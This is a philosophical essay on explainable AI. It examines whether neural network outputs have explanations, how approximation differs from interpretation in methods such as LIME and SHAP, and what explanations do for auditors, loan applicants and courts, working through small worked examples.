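Páez disputes the thesis that every output of a neural network has at least one explanation. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it, the thesis is trivially true. If an explanation is a true description of what produced the output, Páez thinks the thesis is false, because nobody can give such a description for an opaque network.

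Some philosophers regard explanations as things in the world, so that a network would have an explanation just by existing. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected this trivial reading, because they doubt that people who call for explainable AI are asking for explanations of that kind. Their own account concerns explanations that scientists can write down, so it requires a true text.

Páez has several objections to the text that Erasmus and colleagues offer. One is the familiar point that seeing all the weights would not tell us how the inputs relate to the output. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that the deduction is an explanation, not that people can understand it.

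A more serious objection concerns the laws in the deduction. Hempel insisted that a law must be general and cannot be a summary of a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained model is such a summary. It lists the values of individual weights, such as 1 and −1, in an artefact made to do one job.

Páez is right about the weights, but the deduction also contains something general. The small network returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for every x, including inputs nobody has tried, so we can work out what it would return for −7, which we could not do from a list of past outputs. We would do better to treat the weights as particular facts, like the position of the magnet, and to look for the law in the rule that combines them.

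This rule, however, is mathematics. Magnets might not have attracted steel, but ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) had to equal |x|. The computer might have carried out the calculation incorrectly, but whether it does so is a fact about engineering. The deduction is also exact only if it includes the computer's rounding. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, while (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. A strictly true text for the mammogram network would therefore have to specify the order of the additions. Engineers could write it, but it wouldn't look much like an explanation from a law of nature.

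Páez also objects that the four accounts explain only single events, so they cannot explain the whole function that a network computes. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no theory of how to explain laws. Any law can be derived from its conjunction with another law, but "salt dissolves and copper conducts" doesn't explain why copper conducts. Some derivations of general statements are plainly better because they don't assume their conclusion. For example, we can show from the small network's weights that one hidden unit passes on x when x is positive and the other passes on −x when x is negative, so the output is always |x|. The gap Páez found in Hempel's theory therefore doesn't show that any network's function lacks an explanation.

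### Weights that data cannot identify

The most damaging objection, if correct, would be that nobody can check whether the text is true. Páez quotes a standard deep learning textbook, which says that training data often cannot narrow a model's parameters to a single setting. For example, exchanging hidden units gives an equivalent model.

The small network shows how this works. Give the first hidden unit the weight −1 and the second the weight 1, so that they swap places. At the input −3, the first unit now gives 3 and the second gives 0, and the output is still 3. For any input, the network computes

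ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) = |x|.

We could not tell from any record of inputs and outputs, however long, which of the two networks produced it. Ten hidden units with different weights can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders and rescaled in infinitely many ways. If we double a hidden unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight, its contribution stays the same, because ½ × ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x).

Páez concludes that a true description of the model exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects". This doesn't follow, because the textbook is about inferring the parameters from data, and an engineer doesn't need to infer them. The training program saved them in a file, which the computer reads whenever it runs the network. Anyone who opens the file can see whether 1 or −1 comes first.

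The engineer can also test the information in the file. In the original network, setting the second hidden unit to zero changes the output for −3 from 3 to 0 but does not affect the output for 3. In the swapped network, the same change affects only the output for 3.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that researchers who study neural networks have access to their subject that other scientists lack. They know the weights and the architecture, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can change any part of the network as precisely as they like, but they still don't understand how the network does what it does. This is close to how Erasmus and colleagues see the problem, and the opposite of Páez's picture, in which the weights themselves are hidden.

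The weights are hidden from some people. A loan applicant sees only the bank's decision, and a researcher who queries a company's closed model sees only its answers. Neither can check a description of the weights, so for them the objection is a strong one. But the bank or the company could check it, so an explanation exists even when it is kept secret.

The file doesn't show why training produced this arrangement and not the swapped one. The reason is presumably the random numbers from which training started. We don't need to know this part of the network's history to explain why the input −3 gave 3.

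Erasmus and Brunet answered Prasetya within days, but neither seems to have published a reply to Páez, though a short one would be enough on this point.

### Causes or mathematics

Páez rejects the two causal accounts, arguing that a network is not a causal structure. Its units exchange numbers, which are not physical quantities, so talk of signals passing between them is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but Páez thinks describing them would add another layer of complexity, and there would be no way to match physical events to steps in the calculation. Different runs may also use different parts of the hardware.

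This seems right against Salmon's account in particular, which has trouble even with ordinary physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cue stick that gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smear of chalk. The ball can pass both on to the next ball, but only the momentum explains where that ball goes, and Salmon's idea of a causal process doesn't distinguish the two. Similarly, a processor transmits heat as well as the electrical states that represent numbers, so we could trace everything it transmits without learning what mattered to the output.

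But some causal explanations leave out such detail. The encyclopedia also gives the example of economists who explain a rise in orange prices after a frost by the drop in supply, without tracing which customers paid in cash. One could likewise explain a network's output by the values of its hidden units, without tracing any transistors. Overwriting a hidden unit's stored value can change the output, so this is literal causation rather than an analogy with it. Páez suggests that a theory based on what would happen under such changes would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better. They had set aside the best-known theory of this kind because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they didn't want such standards to decide whether something is explainable.

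Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that a model is not a causal structure but thinks it can still be explained. A model approximates a mathematical function and, like other software, is distinct from any particular run of it. For example, a hardware failure can make a run go wrong without changing the program. Buijsman therefore compares explanations of models with explanations in mathematics, which work without causes.

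The output still depends on the input and the weights. If the input had been −7, the output would have been 7, and if the second hidden unit's weight had been −2, the output for −3 would have been 6. We can usually check such claims by running the model again with a different input or weight, whereas in pure mathematics they can require strange suppositions, such as a world where 2 + 2 is not 4. Buijsman goes through the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention, meaning a change that affects the outcome only through the thing we change. He finds that changes to a model meet all of them except the requirement that the relations be causal.

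If explanations don't have to cite causes, it is harder to say why the input explains the output and not the reverse, since an equation can be read both ways. Some philosophers reply that the backward reading is ambiguous. With the absolute value function, for example, an output of 3 could have come from −3 or 3. Buijsman finds this reply inadequate because some programs remove the ambiguity by searching for the input closest to the original that would give a chosen output. If the original input is −3 and the chosen output is 2, such a program would return −2. "Had the output been 2, the input would have been −2" then seems as true as "Had the input been −2, the output would have been 2."

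Buijsman answers that software has a built-in order. Any machine that runs the network must have the input before it can compute the output, and overwriting the output afterwards does not change the input. This is plausible, but it takes the direction of the explanation from the physical runs that the account had set aside. We can see from the mathematics that −3 gives 3, but we rely on the order of the machine's steps to tell which number explains the other.

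This gives the interpretation view a first explanation that survives most of Páez's objections. The derivation of 3 from the weights and the input doesn't require a law of nature or require signals to be physical things. Its premises are true, and anyone with the file can check them. It also determines what the output would have been for any other input. But accepting it as the explanation weakens the claim that familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to networks as they do to anything else. Buijsman says that applying the causal-mechanical account directly to a model fails.

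Some facts about networks have explanations that don't mention weights at all. One of Buijsman's examples concerns three common standards of fairness. Suppose that a network tests people for a disease. It flags a share t of those who carry the disease and clears a share s of those who don't. In a group where a share b are carriers, it flags

bt + (1 − b)(1 − s)

of the people. If t is 0.8 and s is 0.9 for both men and women, but 40% of the women are carriers and only 20% of the men, the network flags 38% of the women and 24% of the men. It treats carriers alike and non-carriers alike, but it cannot also flag the two groups equally often. The only way to meet all three standards while the groups differ in b is to have t = 1 − s, which makes the test useless, because it then flags carriers no more often than anyone else. This explains the unequal rates for every possible network, and reading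 11 million weights would add nothing to it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would look for the first explanation between a theorem about all networks and a list of one network's weights. They argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. For the small network, this might be the two-branch rule, with each branch matched to a hidden unit. An ur-explanation would be far more useful to interpret than a list of weights, but it is less certain to exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb. In such cases, the long calculation may be the only possible explanation of an output.

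## Whether approximation and interpretation should be kept apart

Suppose Erasmus and colleagues are right that a network's long calculation explains its output. A radiologist has that calculation for one mammogram, along with LIME's short formula about patches A and B. The formula is an approximation because it comes close to the network's output. If it also helps the radiologist, Erasmus and colleagues would call it an interpretation of the calculation. Other writers disagree about whether "approximation" and "interpretation" mean the same thing, and some would not call the formula an interpretation at all.

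### Where different writers draw the line

Erasmus and colleagues count approximation as one of several ways to interpret. Páez treats the two as the same, using "interpretative or approximation models" for the simple formulas and trees that stand in for an opaque model. On Páez's usage, someone who has built a good surrogate that its users can follow has nothing left to interpret.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) separates explanation from interpretation. It defines an explanation as the process of describing undisputed facts about a model, such as its weights, input and output, so that people understand the model better. Interpretation comes afterwards and is "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". With LIME, the explanation is the fitting procedure, which produces a list of coefficients. Someone interprets the list by saying that each coefficient measures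 how much a feature influenced the prediction near the input being explained.

Even a model's ordinary outputs have to be interpreted. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per category, and calling the category with the largest number the model's "prediction" is already an interpretation, though few people notice because it is so familiar.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same vocabulary to review 362 publications on evaluating explanations. This is only weak evidence that the vocabulary is spreading, because the two teams share members.

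Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, make a similar cut but name the pieces differently. What a method extracts from the model is evidence, e. An interpretation is a function g that gives the evidence a meaning, and the explanation is the result:

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M),

where M is the model, x the input and ŷ the prediction. An interpretation in this sense is a hypothesis about the part that the evidence plays in the model, so it has to be testable.

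Several recent proposals draw the distinction differently. Zhong calls interpretation "sense-reading", which people do when they receive information, and explanation "sense-giving", which they do when they pass it on. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* distinguishes attempts to explain a model to its users, often using a second, approximate model, from attempts to find out how the original model truly works. Mattioli (2026), in *The Epistemology of Explainable AI*, denies that post hoc approximations are either explanations or interpretations. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, thinks that people can only have interpretations.

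| Source | What a fitted surrogate is | What interpretation is |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | An interpretans, if it helps its user | Relating an explanation to one that is easier to understand |
| Páez | An interpretative model, but not an explanation | Building such a model |
| Palacio and colleagues | The output of an explanation | Giving that output a meaning |
| Rizzo and colleagues | Evidence in one example, interpretation in another | A testable hypothesis about evidence |
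| Zhong | Candidate evidence | A person's reading of evidence, or of someone else's account |
| *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* | An attempt at explanation | Finding out how the model truly works |
| Mattioli | An idealisation | A tested hypothesis about the mechanism |
| Demichelis | An interpretation | An account that is never complete or free of ambiguity |

Some of this disagreement is only about words. Palacio and colleagues cite a definition of *explanation* as a function that turns a less interpretable object into a more interpretable one, which is nearly what Erasmus and colleagues mean by *interpretation*. But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, because approximating a model and saying what the result means can go wrong separately.

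### One approximation, two interpretations

An approximation relates two functions, and how good it is depends only on their outputs, whereas an interpretation, as Erasmus and colleagues define it, relates two explanations. The two thermostat networks show the difference. One computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the other computes 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. They agree on every input from −10 upwards. LIME uses only outputs, so in a narrow neighbourhood of −3 it fits the line −x to both.

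The line needs a different justification in each network. In the original one, a negative x leaves the first hidden unit at 0, and the second produces −x. In the alternative, an x between −10 and 0 also leaves the first hidden unit at 0, but the second produces x + 10, so the output is

0 − (x + 10) + 10 = −x.

Erasmus and colleagues require an interpretation to have a process that connects the simple explanation to the difficult one. Here two different processes lead to the same line, so there are two interpretations but only one approximation. "Approximation" and "interpretation" therefore cannot mean the same thing.

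LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs around one input, without using the network's weights or any earlier explanation. This is a good reason not to say that LIME interprets anything by itself. It's a weaker objection to Erasmus and colleagues, who can say that a person does the interpreting, using LIME's output. The network's full calculation determines its outputs, and the linear model approximates those outputs, so the two are connected even though LIME doesn't use the calculation itself.

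An explanation can also interpret a model without approximating it. The two-branch rule for the small network does this, since its error is zero, and Erasmus and colleagues allow for such cases with their isomorphic type. The tree with 3,999 branches approximates the network very closely but helps nobody. Erasmus and colleagues could call it a failed interpretation, because they make success depend on the user.

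That reply doesn't cover approximations built for purposes other than understanding. To fit the mammogram network onto a small device, an engineer might store each of its 11 million weights in 8 bits instead of 32, which shrinks the file from about 44 megabytes to 11. The new network may approximate the old one very well, but it is just as hard to follow. So only some approximations serve as interpretations, which is all the theory of Erasmus and colleagues requires.

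### Exact numbers with the wrong meaning

Many language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each word in a text a weight when the model combines the words. Anyone with access to the model can read off these weights exactly. People commonly interpreted each weight as a measure of how important its word is to the output. Rizzo and colleagues call this interpretation plausible but say that later research disproved it. Palacio and colleagues say only that researchers have contested it. If the interpretation is wrong, a closer approximation would not have prevented the mistake, because the weights were already exact.

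A bad approximation can also have an accurate interpretation. In the film-review example, LIME's equal-weight formula missed all four scores by 1.5 and gave the word "bad" a coefficient of 0. A reader can correctly interpret the 0 as the word's average effect over texts with and without "not", but would be wrong to conclude that "bad" makes no difference in this review.

This seems to me the best reason to keep approximation and interpretation apart. Somebody says something false only when they use the coefficient to make a claim about the program. The coefficient isn't false, and neither is the statement that the formula misses by 1.5.

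### Whether an approximate interpretans explains anything

Erasmus and colleagues say that an interpretans is itself an explanation, and a deductive explanation needs true premises. But an approximate interpretans has a false premise, such as "the network computes the three-branch rule". If this means it isn't an explanation, approximative interpretation doesn't relate two explanations, as their definition requires, and the definition excludes the methods they most wanted it to cover.

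One could relax the demand for truth. Mattioli points out that Hempel called this demand "factuality", although writers on explainable AI often call it "factivity", a term from linguistics for verbs like "know" (nobody can know something false). Later philosophers weakened the demand. Ernest Nagel, for instance, asked only that there be reasonable evidence for the premises and no compelling reason to think them false. This helps scientists who cannot be sure of their best theory, but the three-branch rule still fails Nagel's test, because running the small network on −2.9 gives a compelling reason to think the rule false.

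Hempel also used the term "potential explanation" for something that meets every condition for an explanation except truth. Erasmus and colleagues could require only that the interpretans be a potential explanation. This small change would repair the definition, but a false theory such as the phlogiston theory could then also qualify.

A more promising reply is that an approximate interpretans truly explains something weaker. Take LIME's formula for the mammogram,

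probability of "dense" ≈ 0.10 + 0.36a + 0.12b,

and suppose that it is never off by more than 0.05, whichever patches are visible. For the complete mammogram it gives 0.58, so the true probability lies between 0.53 and 0.63. That doesn't explain why the probability was exactly 0.60. But a category with more than half the probability must be the most probable one, so it does yield the label "dense". For the label, the weaker claim is all we need.

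The same error is too large to support the claim about patch A. Without patch A, the formula gives 0.22, just under the 0.25 that "dense" would need to win. With an error of up to 0.05, the probability could be as high as 0.27, so "dense" might still win. The claim about patch A follows only if the error is below 0.03, while the label follows if it is below 0.08.

The reply's weakness is that someone has to establish the error. Two patches give only four versions of the mammogram, but running the network on all four would include the complete mammogram, whose label we wanted to explain, and a premise we got by looking up that label can't explain it. It would be better to derive the error from the network itself, as we can for the three-branch rule. For inputs between −4 and −2, the small network's output lies between 2 and 4, so we know without testing that a rule that gives 3 there is never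 off by more than 1. Such a derivation is also a process of interpretation in the sense of Erasmus and colleagues, because it connects the simple rule to the calculation. It is much harder to carry out for a network with 11 million weights.

An approximation can be an explanation if its error is stated and there is some evidence for that error besides the output being explained. Even then, it mostly explains coarse facts such as labels. LIME usually gives a list of coefficients without a stated error, which does not meet this standard.

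Mattioli prefers to call such methods idealisations rather than approximations or interpretations. The argument relies on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that interpreting a black box means guessing at its hidden mechanism, giving each part a role, and testing the guess against the facts. By this standard, the two-branch rule counts as an interpretation of the original small network, because each branch matches a hidden unit and we can check this by switching the units off. LIME does not count as interpretation because it involves no guess about any hidden unit.

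Bunge's standard is useful for claims about how a network works, but it is too strict as a definition. The radiologist who learns that greying out patch A changes the label has learned something true about the network without guessing how it works inside. "Idealisation" may also be too generous a name, since Sullivan doubts whether LIME and SHAP meet the standards for one.

### The case for leaving them together

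Most working methods approximate and interpret at the same time. LIME weighs mismatch and complexity together, rather than finding the closest approximation first and then making it readable. Interpretation begins even earlier, when someone chooses to describe a review as a set of words or a mammogram as a set of patches. Zhong's breakdown of LIME lists converting features into a readable form separately from fitting the surrogate. If the network compares the left side of the image with the right, a formula about single patches can't express the comparison, whatever meaning people later give its coefficients. The order in Palacio and colleagues, with the output first and the meaning second, therefore oversimplifies how these methods work.

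Rizzo and colleagues have trouble applying their distinction between evidence and interpretation. They list a tree that mimics the model as an example of evidence. The additive formula that SHAP fits to the model's predictions on inputs near x is a surrogate too, but they treat it as part of the interpretation and the predictions as the evidence.

These cases show that nobody can point to the moment when a method stops approximating and starts interpreting, but not that the results have to be judged together. Once LIME has run, anyone can calculate the mismatch without the complexity penalty and separately test any claim based on the coefficients. The inconsistency in Rizzo and colleagues also disappears if the tree and the formula both count as evidence and the claim about the model counts as the interpretation.

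A more practical objection is that researchers have not agreed on definitions, so a distinction that relies on the word "interpretation" will confuse as many readers as it helps. Most of the dictionaries that Palacio and colleagues consulted define "interpretation" using "explanation" or "explain". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* has a glossary that reserves "interpretation attempt" for work on how a model functions from the inside, but the glossary also describes mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts, as an "explanation attempt". Páez warns that if anything that improves understanding counts as an explanation, the word no longer has a definite meaning, and the same could easily happen to "interpretation".

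I think this objection counts against the words "approximation" and "interpretation" but not against the distinction between them. A researcher can make the distinction without either word by writing "the formula is off by at most 0.05" and "we claim that patch A caused the label", and readers on every side will know what to check.

### Rabbits, wolves and snow

Demichelis reserves "explainability" for accounts as free of ambiguity as mathematics, and concludes that LIME and SHAP offer only interpretation because they never match the model completely. This would make approximation error the defining feature of an interpretation, so the exact two-branch rule would no longer count as one. It also treats ambiguity as the difficulty, although a network's calculation is mathematics, however long it is, and contains no ambiguity. Demichelis grants elsewhere that someone could see all the calculations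 and still not comprehend them.

A second argument draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist meeting speakers of an unknown language. One of them points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or a rabbit in that position. Demichelis compares this with a network trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow. The network may learn to use the label "wolf" for snow, and nothing in its training would correct it.

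People who interpret a network face the same problem as Quine's linguist. LIME's coefficient for patch A could refer to the patch's whiteness, texture or edges, even if the formula matched the network perfectly. Quine's example therefore supports a distinction that Demichelis does not draw, between how well a surrogate fits the network and what its parts refer to.

The comparison with Quine makes the problem look more hopeless than it usually is. An engineer can test whether the network detects wolves or snow by showing it a wolf on grass and snow without a wolf, and seeing which one it labels "wolf". No such test could separate Quine's hardest cases, such as "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit", because nobody can point to one without pointing to the other.

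Networks have cases like this too. In the original thermostat network, the second hidden unit is active whenever the room is colder than the thermostat's setting. We could call it a detector of cold rooms or of rooms that need heating. If the two descriptions cover exactly the same inputs, no experiment on the network favours either, so whoever describes the unit has to choose between them.

### Which errors to report, and who answers for the meaning

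If a hospital publishes "largest error 0.05" for the mammogram formula, its radiologists can accept the label, but not the claim that the label depends on patch A. Mattioli asks who should decide how much truth is enough in an explanation, and suggests stricter limits where mistakes do more harm. Nobody has to decide in this example, because the limits follow from the claims: 0.08 for the label and 0.03 for its dependence on patch A. A useful report would state the error next to the claim it is meant to support.

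We can't tell from a fidelity score whether whiteness was what mattered in patch A, or whether radiologists understand the result. Palacio and colleagues suggest testing explanations automatically and interpretations with people, but radiologists' reactions can't show whether an interpretation is true. Rizzo and colleagues address this by separating *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an interpretation describes what the model does, from *plausibility*, which is how well an explanation agrees with the user's own understanding of the model.

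People are bad at judging faithfulness by eye. Dembinsky and colleagues describe heatmaps that mark the regions behind a classification. A sensible-looking heatmap can mean that the network and the explanation method both work, or that both have failed. An odd one can mean that the network relies on the wrong region and the method correctly shows this, or that the network works and the method doesn't. By their count, someone who goes by appearances reaches the right conclusion only when both work, which is one of the four cases.

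Rizzo and colleagues also sketch a single score for the faithfulness of an explanation,

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ,

where i runs over the steps of the model's calculation that involve the evidence, φᵢ is how faithfully the interpretation describes step i, and εᵢ is how much of that step the evidence covers. Their suggestions for measuring ε don't work well. For attention, they use the share of the model's parameters that belong to the attention layer. By that measure, the second hidden unit's incoming weight would count for a quarter of the small network, although for negative inputs it determines the whole output. For SHAP, they use the share of possible nearby inputs on which someone has run the model. If there are infinitely many such inputs, the share is zero however many runs there are, and by their own definition no SHAP explanation could then be faithful. It is safer to report the separate errors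 than to combine them like this.

Palacio and colleagues hold the people who propose a method responsible for stating how others may interpret its output. They treat an interpretation as a kind of contract, like the key showing which colours on a heatmap stand for high values. A reader's background may affect how quickly they understand the key, but not what the colours mean. Zhong describes a longer process in which an analyst interprets the evidence and gives an account of it, and the recipient then interprets that account, perhaps not as the analyst intended.

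The contract works for the general meaning of a method's numbers. LIME's creators can say that a coefficient describes a linear fit near one input, and they are responsible if it doesn't. But they have never seen the hospital's mammograms, so they can't promise that the coefficient for patch A is about white tissue. Anyone at the hospital who writes "white tissue" in place of "patch A" is making a new claim and should answer for it.

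Zhong would have analysts record each claim's source, the operation that produced it, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. For "patch A adds 0.36 to the probability", the source would be the network's outputs for the four versions of the mammogram, and the operation would be LIME's fit. The scope would be this one mammogram, an assumption would be that a grey patch stands for a missing one, and a limitation would be the error of up to 0.05. For "the white tissue in patch A mattered", the analyst would have no experiment to list as the source, so Zhong's rules would require marking the claim unresolved. Zhong concedes that a complete record does not make a claim correct, but a radiologist who reads this record can see that nobody has tested the part about white tissue.

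## What explanations are for, and whether they deliver it

People want explanations of AI models for several purposes, and whether an explanation is good enough depends on the purpose. A radiologist, for example, may know exactly what supports the claim about patch A and still be no better at predicting the network's next label.

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if

income − 2 × debt ≥ 20,

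with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant earns 30 and, according to the bank's records, owes 10. The left-hand side comes to 10, so the program refuses the loan.

An auditor who wants to predict the program's other decisions needs the rule, or something close to it. The applicant may only want to know how to get a loan next year, and "you would have got it with an income of 40" is enough for that. But suppose the bank's records are out of date and the applicant really owes 5. The left-hand side should then have been 20, and the program should have approved the loan. The sentence about income is true, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the debt. A judge who wants to know whether the refusal was justified has to learn that the program counts a euro of debt twice as much as a euro of income, and then decide whether it should. Nobody can settle that second question by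 studying the program.

On the approximation view, explanations are mainly for predicting and auditing models. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to audit a classifier and found that it relied on the word "Posting". Fidelity matters to anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior from its surrogate. On the interpretation view, the explanation is already true, and the further aim is for a particular user to understand it. Erasmus and colleagues leave open what understanding consists of, a question Páez tries to answer without requiring the explanation to be true.

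### Understanding as success in use

After rejecting scientific explanation as a template for explaining networks, Páez sees three options. Researchers could stipulate a meaning for "explanation", stop requiring explanations to be true, or give up looking for a single meaning. Páez takes the third, reasoning that all the methods are supposed to help people understand a model, and if they do, it hardly matters whether we call them explanations.

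Understanding something takes more than knowing its cause. Páez borrows an example from Henk de Regt about a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming. To understand the warming, the student must also grasp how the two are connected, which takes some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. In an earlier paper, Páez writes that someone who knows only the fact cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883.

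Páez argues that we can judge understanding by performance, even though "grasping" is a vague word and older philosophers of science such as Hempel set understanding aside as a psychological matter. According to the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, people understand something if they can correctly infer what would have happened had things been different, and how to bring about a change they want. Páez adds that people show understanding when they repair a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. Someone who understands the loan program can work out that it would approve a person who earns 50 and owes 10. They may also notice that an applicant could get a loan by moving a debt into a relative's name.

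On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and anyone can test for it without guessing at a person's mental state. The standard for understanding also varies with the setting. Seventeenth-century physicists found forces intelligible only if bodies touched, while physicists after Newton accepted gravity acting across empty space. Páez expects scientists to need a detailed map of causes, whereas a short decision tree might be enough for other users, even if it includes some accidental correlations.

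The most controversial part of the account is that understanding doesn't require truth. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which is partly why passengers can read it. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. Páez thinks surrogates can work the same way if they are, in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, "true enough" of the models they stand for.

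These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Páez draws. The map correctly shows the lines, stations and intersections that passengers use. If it showed two lines crossing where they don't, people would get lost. So to be useful, a representation must be true of the features its users rely on. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep the requirement of truth, since someone who drew false what-if inferences would presumably not have understood. Páez objects that nobody can check many what-if statements, which scientists accept only because a theory implies them. That is a fair objection about the climate, but anyone with access to a network can check such statements by changing the input and running the network again.

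We can keep most of Páez's account by saying that a surrogate may be false in any way that doesn't affect its answers to the questions its users will ask. The three-branch rule would then provide a rough understanding of the small network between −4 and 4, but it would give the wrong answer to anyone who asked about −7: 3 instead of the network's 7.

Páez recommends surrogates that cover the whole model, such as small trees, rule lists and linear models with few features. They show how features combine, and a person can follow the other branches of a tree to see what would have changed the result. According to the earlier paper, a good surrogate must fit the model well enough, come with adequate information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users. Páez notes that researchers had neglected how long people take to understand a surrogate, although a doctor with five minutes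 and an auditor with a month could not use the same one.

A criticism in the earlier paper would also apply to most of the surrogates that Páez favours. In that paper, Páez says that people who study only how a model's outputs vary with its inputs have, to some extent, given up on explaining it and are trusting it like an oracle. But researchers usually fit surrogate trees to a model's inputs and outputs too. A tree covers more cases than a single LIME explanation, but it contains no more information about what happens inside the model.

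### Experts and the people a decision affects

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates to scientific models, but they think the comparison counts against giving surrogates to the public. Engineers can use Newton's physics safely because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales. To use a surrogate safely, people need to know where it matches the original model, where it doesn't, and where nobody has checked. A loan applicant who doesn't know this may be badly misled. Experts who do can use the surrogate to answer their own what-if questions, so Mittelstadt and colleagues call it a "do it yourself kit" for explanations.

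To find out what would suit such people better, Mittelstadt and colleagues turn to Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, because people want only one or two of the many causes, and social, because the explainer adapts to what the listener already believes and can answer further questions.

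A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 40", has the first two features. One method for finding them searches for

arg min over c, max over λ, of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x),

where x is the applicant's data, T is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures the distance between two sets of data. The first term grows without limit as λ increases unless f(c) equals T, so the search settles on the closest c that gives the desired output. Since f is the original model and not a surrogate, the statement about c involves no approximation.

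One of Páez's objections to relying on such explanations is that the closest alternative depends on how we measure distance. If we change one feature at a time in the loan example, the applicant could either earn 10 more or owe 5 less. The change in debt is smaller in euros. But if incomes typically differ by 20 between applicants and debts by 5, the change in income is half a typical difference and the change in debt is a whole one. A method that measures changes relative to typical differences would therefore select the change in income.

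Many methods also assume that the features can change independently. Suppose the applicant takes a second job that pays 10 and borrows 5 to buy a car for the commute. The left-hand side is now 40 − 30 = 10, the same as before, and the program rejects the application again. The counterfactual was true only if the debt stayed the same.

Páez's deeper objection is that people can learn from a counterfactual how to change an output, but not why it changes. This is correct, but it matters more for some aims than for others. An applicant who wants a loan may not care why the program works as it does, but an auditor given one counterfactual learns almost nothing about the program's other decisions. Günther and colleagues' result on informative explanations also suggests that a counterfactual may not narrow down what a complicated model does on other inputs.

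Mittelstadt and colleagues are themselves cautious about counterfactuals, because a single alternative may not be relevant to what the person wants to know. Their main concern is that people should be able to contest decisions. Whoever chooses the explanation can discourage this, for example by citing a postcode when the postcode stands in for a legally protected characteristic. The bank in our example could do so without misleading anyone about its program. By giving every applicant a true counterfactual about income, it could avoid questions about its records of their debts. Besides an accurate explanation, an applicant who wants to contest a decision therefore needs to know which data the program used and be able to ask about them.

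The disagreement with Páez is narrower than it first appears, because both sides want people to know a surrogate's limits. They differ over whether someone who has just received a refusal letter can realistically be expected to know them, which experiments could settle.

### Judging whether a decision was justified

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people often don't need a complete or fully faithful account of how a model reached a decision to judge whether it was justified, and that a brief explanation that allows accurate predictions is often enough. Suppose a city council bans tall buildings. It could publish scans of its members' brains at the moment of the vote, or list the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority. Citizens would need the list to judge the ban, and the scans would only overwhelm them with detail. Zerilli sees no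 reason to demand more from a network that does an official's job than from the official.

The argument uses Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A person playing against a chess program does better to assume that it "wants" to win than to trace its code. Zerilli claims only that people can usefully describe some learned patterns in this way, not that networks literally have beliefs. Zerilli's examples include another classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. "It believes that snow means wolf" is a crude description, but it is enough for someone to reject the classification. Similarly, if a parole tool linked Hispanic heritage with criminality, a prisoner could challenge its score without seeing its weights.

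Zerilli requires predictive accuracy as a check on the stated reasons. If certain factors really produced a decision, we should be able to predict the decision from them. The predictions need to be significantly better than chance, and no worse than those we could make from the reasons human officials give.

This check fails when two features always occur together. The program predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Suppose everyone in the north of the town has more than three and nobody in the south does. A rule that predicts an arrest for everyone in the north and nobody in the south would then match every decision, but a court that struck down the program for using people's addresses would be wrong about how it works, because it uses their earlier offences.

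Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading, but valuable as long as it predicts the scores. It helps someone who wants to know whom the model affects. But a court deciding whether the model treats people unlawfully may need to know whether race was an input, because the law can treat direct use of race differently from reliance on something correlated with it. Someone can find this out by changing one feature at a time, without reading the weights. Zerilli's argument therefore holds under a stronger condition, that the explanation must correctly predict the effect of changing each feature it cites.

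Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. A doctor who learns that asthma raised a patient's predicted chance of recovery knows the reason for the prediction but still can't tell whether to act on it. These patients probably recover more often because hospitals treat them more aggressively, so sending them home as low-risk would be dangerous. No description of the model's weights would reveal this, because it is a fact about hospitals. But engineers who want to repair a faulty model do need to know how it works inside.

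### What people can do with an explanation

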